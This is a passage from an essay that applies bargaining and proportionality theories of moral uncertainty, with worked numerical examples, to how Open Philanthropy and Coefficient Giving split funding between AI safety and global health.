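Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, avoid this problem by giving each moral theory bargaining power in proportion to the funder's credence in it. Splitting a theory into two identical copies then changes nothing, because the copies have the same combined power as the original. The method adapts a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, the funder picks the option that maximizes

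(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's values according to the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of what happens if they reach no agreement. We can call that outcome the *fallback*.

Now let the funder give a share x of the budget to AI and the rest to global health. Suppose that each theory values only its own cause, that the returns are a₁x^α₁ and a₂(1 − x)^α₂, and that neither cause gets anything without an agreement. Taking logarithms, the funder has to maximize

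p₁α₁ log x + p₂α₂ log(1 − x) + a constant.

This is largest when

x ÷ (1 − x) = p₁α₁ ÷ p₂α₂.

Each cause's share is therefore proportional to credence times α. a₁ and a₂, which measure how much is at stake, appear only in the constant. Even if AI grants do a trillion times as much good on the longtermist theory as health grants do on the near-termist theory, AI's share is the same as if the two did equal good.

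With 60% credence in the longtermist theory and the same α for both causes, the split is 60/40. But if α is 0.3 for AI, close to Karnofsky's curve, and 0.9 for health, AI gets 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.36), or a third. With these values, losing 1% of its funding reduces what AI work achieves by about 0.3% and what health work achieves by about 0.9%. The longtermist therefore concedes money more readily, even with the higher credence.

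Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts from a simpler idea. A donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations would give 60% of her donations to the first cause and 40% to the second. The paper's summary describes each theory as owning a share of the donor's resources, to be used as that theory recommends. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) also divides the resources by credence, but then lets representatives of the theories bargain.

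Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop the idea further in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, which keeps Nash's method but changes the fallback. If there is no deal, each theory's share of the money goes to whatever is best according to that theory. A deal replaces this division only when the result would be better according to both theories.

Such deals are useful when gifts made on behalf of different theories would otherwise undo each other. In one of their cases, Jane gives half her money to a fertility programme because more births are good on one theory, and half to contraception because more births are bad on another. The two gifts cancel out, so the result is worth 0 on both theories. Giving everything to bed nets would be worth 3 on both, so the theories' representatives would agree to that. AI safety and bed nets don't cancel out in this way. If only AI safety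 has value on one theory and only bed nets on the other, neither side can gain without the other losing, and the money stays split according to the credences.

### Who chooses the fallback?

When people bargain, what happens if the talks fail is often a matter of fact. Theories can't walk out of a negotiation, so the philosopher has to choose a fallback for them. Besides having each theory get the worst result available, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider picking one theory at random, with a probability equal to the funder's credence in it, and giving it everything. The table shows how the choice affects AI's share when the longtermist theory has 60% credence:

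| If there is no agreement | α is 0.3 for both causes | α is 0.3 for AI and 0.9 for health |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cause gets anything | 60% | 33% |
| A weighted coin toss decides which cause gets everything | 67% | 43% |
| Each theory spends a share equal to its credence | 60% | 60% |

A critic could propose another fallback, in which a funder who maximizes expected value gives everything to AI if no bargain is reached. The longtermist would then have no reason to accept less. Someone who rejects this fallback because it favours AI too strongly has already decided that the stakes shouldn't determine the split.

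Many people find bargaining attractive because it ignores the stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues see it as an advantage that a tiny credence in a religion that promises to save souls from hell can't determine where all of someone's money goes. But ignoring the stakes also means that a funder who learned that the future could hold a million times more people than expected would have no reason to give more to AI risk, unless the discovery also changed the funder's credences or how quickly returns diminish.

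Another objection is that one donor's conflicting moral views aren't separate people with claims on the money. If Tuna and Moskovitz had promised 40% of their money to someone else, spending it on AI would wrong that person. But finding a moral theory 40% plausible doesn't oblige them to spend 40% of their money as it recommends. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that moral theories may have no common scale of value, and that someone torn between them should look for a good compromise instead of a good gamble.

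That reply is reasonable for purely moral doubts, but much of the doubt about AI spending concerns facts. If a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that a grant will achieve nothing, it should discount the grant's value by 40%, and nobody would suggest reserving 40% of the budget for people who think the grant is useless. According to Cotra, Open Philanthropy's near-termists don't firmly believe that the future is worthless. Some doubt that adding people is good, but others doubt that anyone can lower existential risk, or don't want to rely on work that gives so little feedback. A funder using a bargaining method would have to separate the moral doubts from the factual ones, which Karnofsky found very hard.

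Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that, when returns are constant, their method can rank a 60/40 split equally with a weighted coin toss that has a 60% chance of giving everything to AI risk. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss.

Their method can also give different answers depending on which decisions the funder considers together. In one example, Jenny has equal credence in two theories and must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to prevent extinction or to help homeless people. One theory gives more weight to the donation, and the other to the killing. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both at once, she should refuse to kill and give the money to prevent extinction, which follows each theory on the decision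 it weights more heavily. A foundation could likewise reach one split by bargaining over its budget alone and another by including its investments and political work.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. When they published the final paper in 2024, they regarded this as an open question. The version they had in mind rescales the theories so that none dominates, as variance normalization does, and therefore doesn't support giving nearly everything to AI either.

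### Halfway between 20% and nearly everything

Open Philanthropy didn't want to ignore the stakes completely. Its 2018 post imagines a funder with 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B. If B is correct, its best opportunities are 1,000 times as good as A's are if A is correct. A dollar for B then has an expected value of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, which is 250 times the 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A. A funder who maximizes expected value would give B nearly everything, while one who splits its money in proportion to its credences would give B 20%.

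Open Philanthropy expected to make "some degree of compromise", in which worldviews with more at stake would probably get more than their credences suggested but less than maximizing expected value would give them. Its reason, given in a footnote, is that it is unclear where and how far the worldviews lack a common unit of value. This is a sensible reason to avoid both extremes, but it doesn't determine which share between 20% and nearly 100% is right.

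There is more than one natural halfway point between maximizing and splitting the money by credence. If returns are logarithmic, maximizing gives B 250 times as much money as A, or 99.6% of the total, while splitting by credence gives B 20%. The average of these shares is about 60%. We could instead average the ratios of B's money to A's, which are 250 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is about 7.9, which gives B 89%.

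The two methods diverge further as the stakes rise. If B's opportunities are a trillion times as good as A's instead of 1,000 times, averaging the shares still gives B about 60%, while averaging the ratios gives it more than 99.999%. Only averaging the shares caps B's share, and the idea of a compromise gives us no reason to prefer that method.

Karnofsky had earlier mentioned a way to derive the share. A funder could estimate the probability that the worldviews are comparable, then divide its money between the allocation it would choose if they are and the one it would choose if they aren't. With a 50% chance of each, half the money would follow the maximizing rule and half would follow the credences, which again gives B about 60%. But the funder would still have to justify dividing money in proportion to probabilities, and whether to do that is what the proposal is meant to settle. If it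 asked instead which allocation does the most expected good, it would again give everything to B, because B might be 250 times better.

A limit on how much impact donors give up would at least rule out some shares. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that he favoured people going easy on themselves, as long as this reduced their impact by less than about half. If returns are constant, AI has to get at least half the money to meet that limit. But on his own curve, a tenth of the money achieves half as much as all of it. The lowest share the principle allows is therefore 50% or 10%, depending on how quickly returns diminish.

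### How much the practical reasons support

Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for working in several fields also don't depend on a theory of moral uncertainty. One is *option value*, the value of being able to change course later. Karnofsky thought that some other worldview might look much stronger in ten years. A funder that already had experienced staff and good contacts in the relevant field could then expand quickly.

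Keeping this option costs fairly little. He saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback, and expected rapidly diminishing returns from adding more people. Open Philanthropy thought that attracting the best staff and grantees in some areas of policy might take about $20 million a year. Five programmes of that size would cost $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

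Another reason is that a funder needs feedback. Someone who puts everything into one long shot might fail despite choosing well, or succeed by luck. If ten independent causes each have a 10% chance of a major success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Having none succeed would then be some evidence of bad judgment. Karnofsky acknowledged that ten bets are still very few, and that the same people and methods are behind all of them. The benefit also depends more on the number of causes than on the size of each budget, and a success in criminal justice reform is little evidence about whether AI grants work.

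Working in several fields also makes a funder useful to more donors. Many people want to do as much good as possible but disagree with Open Philanthropy about AI or animals, and it could advise them only if it knew the fields they cared about. Karnofsky added that lessons from one field can help in another, that varied work is good for morale and recruitment, and that journalists can understand a funder's motives more easily when some of its causes are familiar. Other donors have since joined Coefficient Giving, which suggests that he was right to take their needs seriously. But serving them takes knowledgeable staff and a record of good grants, which may not require half of Good Ventures' money.

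Open Philanthropy set its minimum of $50 million a year each for policy and science partly to retain top scientists and policy specialists. Some of this money could also serve other buckets. For example, Open Philanthropy was already funding research that it considered both excellent science and a way to reduce pandemic risk. But it wanted some variety, so it couldn't meet the whole minimum with work on a single topic.

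The remaining minimum is for *straightforward charity*, helping people in ways that don't depend on exotic or speculative claims. Karnofsky wanted to be ethical by many different standards. He said that if he gave away billions but almost nothing to proven ways of helping the poor, he would feel he had failed by one of those standards. He also thought that a costly and obviously generous commitment would give people reason to trust a funder whose other projects seemed strange. Other members of the organisation's board mostly didn't share this reasoning, but they agreed that the money was important. Without it, they would have worried more about deceiving themselves.

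Karnofsky thought that less than 1% of the capital would clearly be too little for this purpose, and that more than 50% would clearly be too much if other opportunities seemed likely to do far more good. He settled on about 10%, but admitted he had no fully satisfying explanation of why the allocation mattered. Half of the 10% would be a fixed 5% of each year's giving, because a commitment that ended years ago is weak evidence of a funder's values today. GiveWell could spend the other half whenever it would do the most good. It chose to spend this half quickly, which resulted in $75 million for its top charities in 2017.

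For a funder that gives $1 billion a year, these minimums are $100 million for straightforward charity and $50 million each for policy and science. They total 20%, which leaves up to 80% for AI. At $3 billion a year, they total about 13%, because the sums for policy and science don't grow with the budget. A critic can therefore accept all of these reasons and still want 80% for AI, but not 99%.

The practical minimum of 10% is also too small to explain Coefficient Giving's current spending. If Tuna and Moskovitz have about $20 billion left, 10% is $2 billion, less than half of the $4.5 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. To justify the rest, Coefficient Giving needs either the other reasons it gave, such as the new donors it expects, or a fortune much larger than $20 billion.

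### Why Cotra and Berger don't go all in

Cotra described the case for longtermism as a train to "crazy town". Near-termists at Open Philanthropy get off before the stop where preventing extinction is all that matters, and longtermists stay on. She told 80,000 Hours that she had been more in favour of committing fully to longtermism until she thought about where the same reasoning leads after that stop.

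One step in this line of thought is the *doomsday argument*. If trillions of people are still to come, it seems a remarkable coincidence that we are among the first 100 billion or so, so perhaps humanity will die out soon whatever we do. Another is the *simulation argument*. A huge future civilization might run many simulations of times like ours, in which case we may be living in one. Cotra didn't accept either conclusion, but the reasoning had become stranger than she was comfortable with, and this made her more sympathetic to people who had become uncomfortable one step earlier.

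An unacceptable result is some evidence against the reasoning behind it, so this is more than a dislike of strange conclusions. But the doomsday and simulation arguments can also go into an expected value calculation, where they lower the number of future people a grant can be expected to save. They don't justify setting aside any particular share for nets.

Cotra also rejected diminishing returns as a reason to split money between worldviews. She thought they were a good reason to fund biosecurity alongside AI, but not global health, because longtermists may think the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present.

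Cotra preferred to mix three rules. Some of the money would go to the worldview with the most at stake, some would be split by credence, and perhaps a quarter would follow fairness agreements. She didn't say how to divide the other three-quarters between the first two rules. If half of it went to longtermism as the worldview with the most at stake, and the other half followed a one-third credence in longtermism, longtermist causes would get 37.5% + 12.5% = 50% of the total. Fairness agreements could raise this to as much as 75%. That fits Open Philanthropy's 2018 expectation of at least 50%, but the result depends on weights that each person has to choose by judgment. Cotra guessed that the shares her colleagues would give longtermism differed by no more than about a factor of two.

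By the time of the interview, Open Philanthropy was moving from three large worldviews towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate each bucket's cost-effectiveness in its own units, then consider how speculative it was, how much feedback it gave and how easily they might be fooling themselves. Expanding vaccine production looks good on all three counts. Paying unproven people to retrain for AI safety research looks worse, so staff would want a higher estimate of its value before funding it. This lets a funder treat grants within AI safety differently, but the funder still has to decide how much a lack of feedback should count against a grant.

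Berger doesn't want a funder to commit fully to any one cause's internal logic, and he also objects that the maximizing calculation is unstable. He argues that a funder who assigns probabilities to conflicting views about chickens and calculates the expected value will probably spend everything or nothing on them, and he thinks both results are misguided. But a funder who gives 95% of its money to AI avoids both extremes.

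Coefficient Giving now generally allocates money by credibility, which resembles the proportional approach more than the 2018 compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise describe Moskovitz and Tuna as giving in "(apparent) accordance with Proportionality". If Coefficient Giving followed proportionality strictly, longtermist causes could get nearly all the money only if the funders were nearly certain of longtermism, and AI would still have to share that money with biosecurity.
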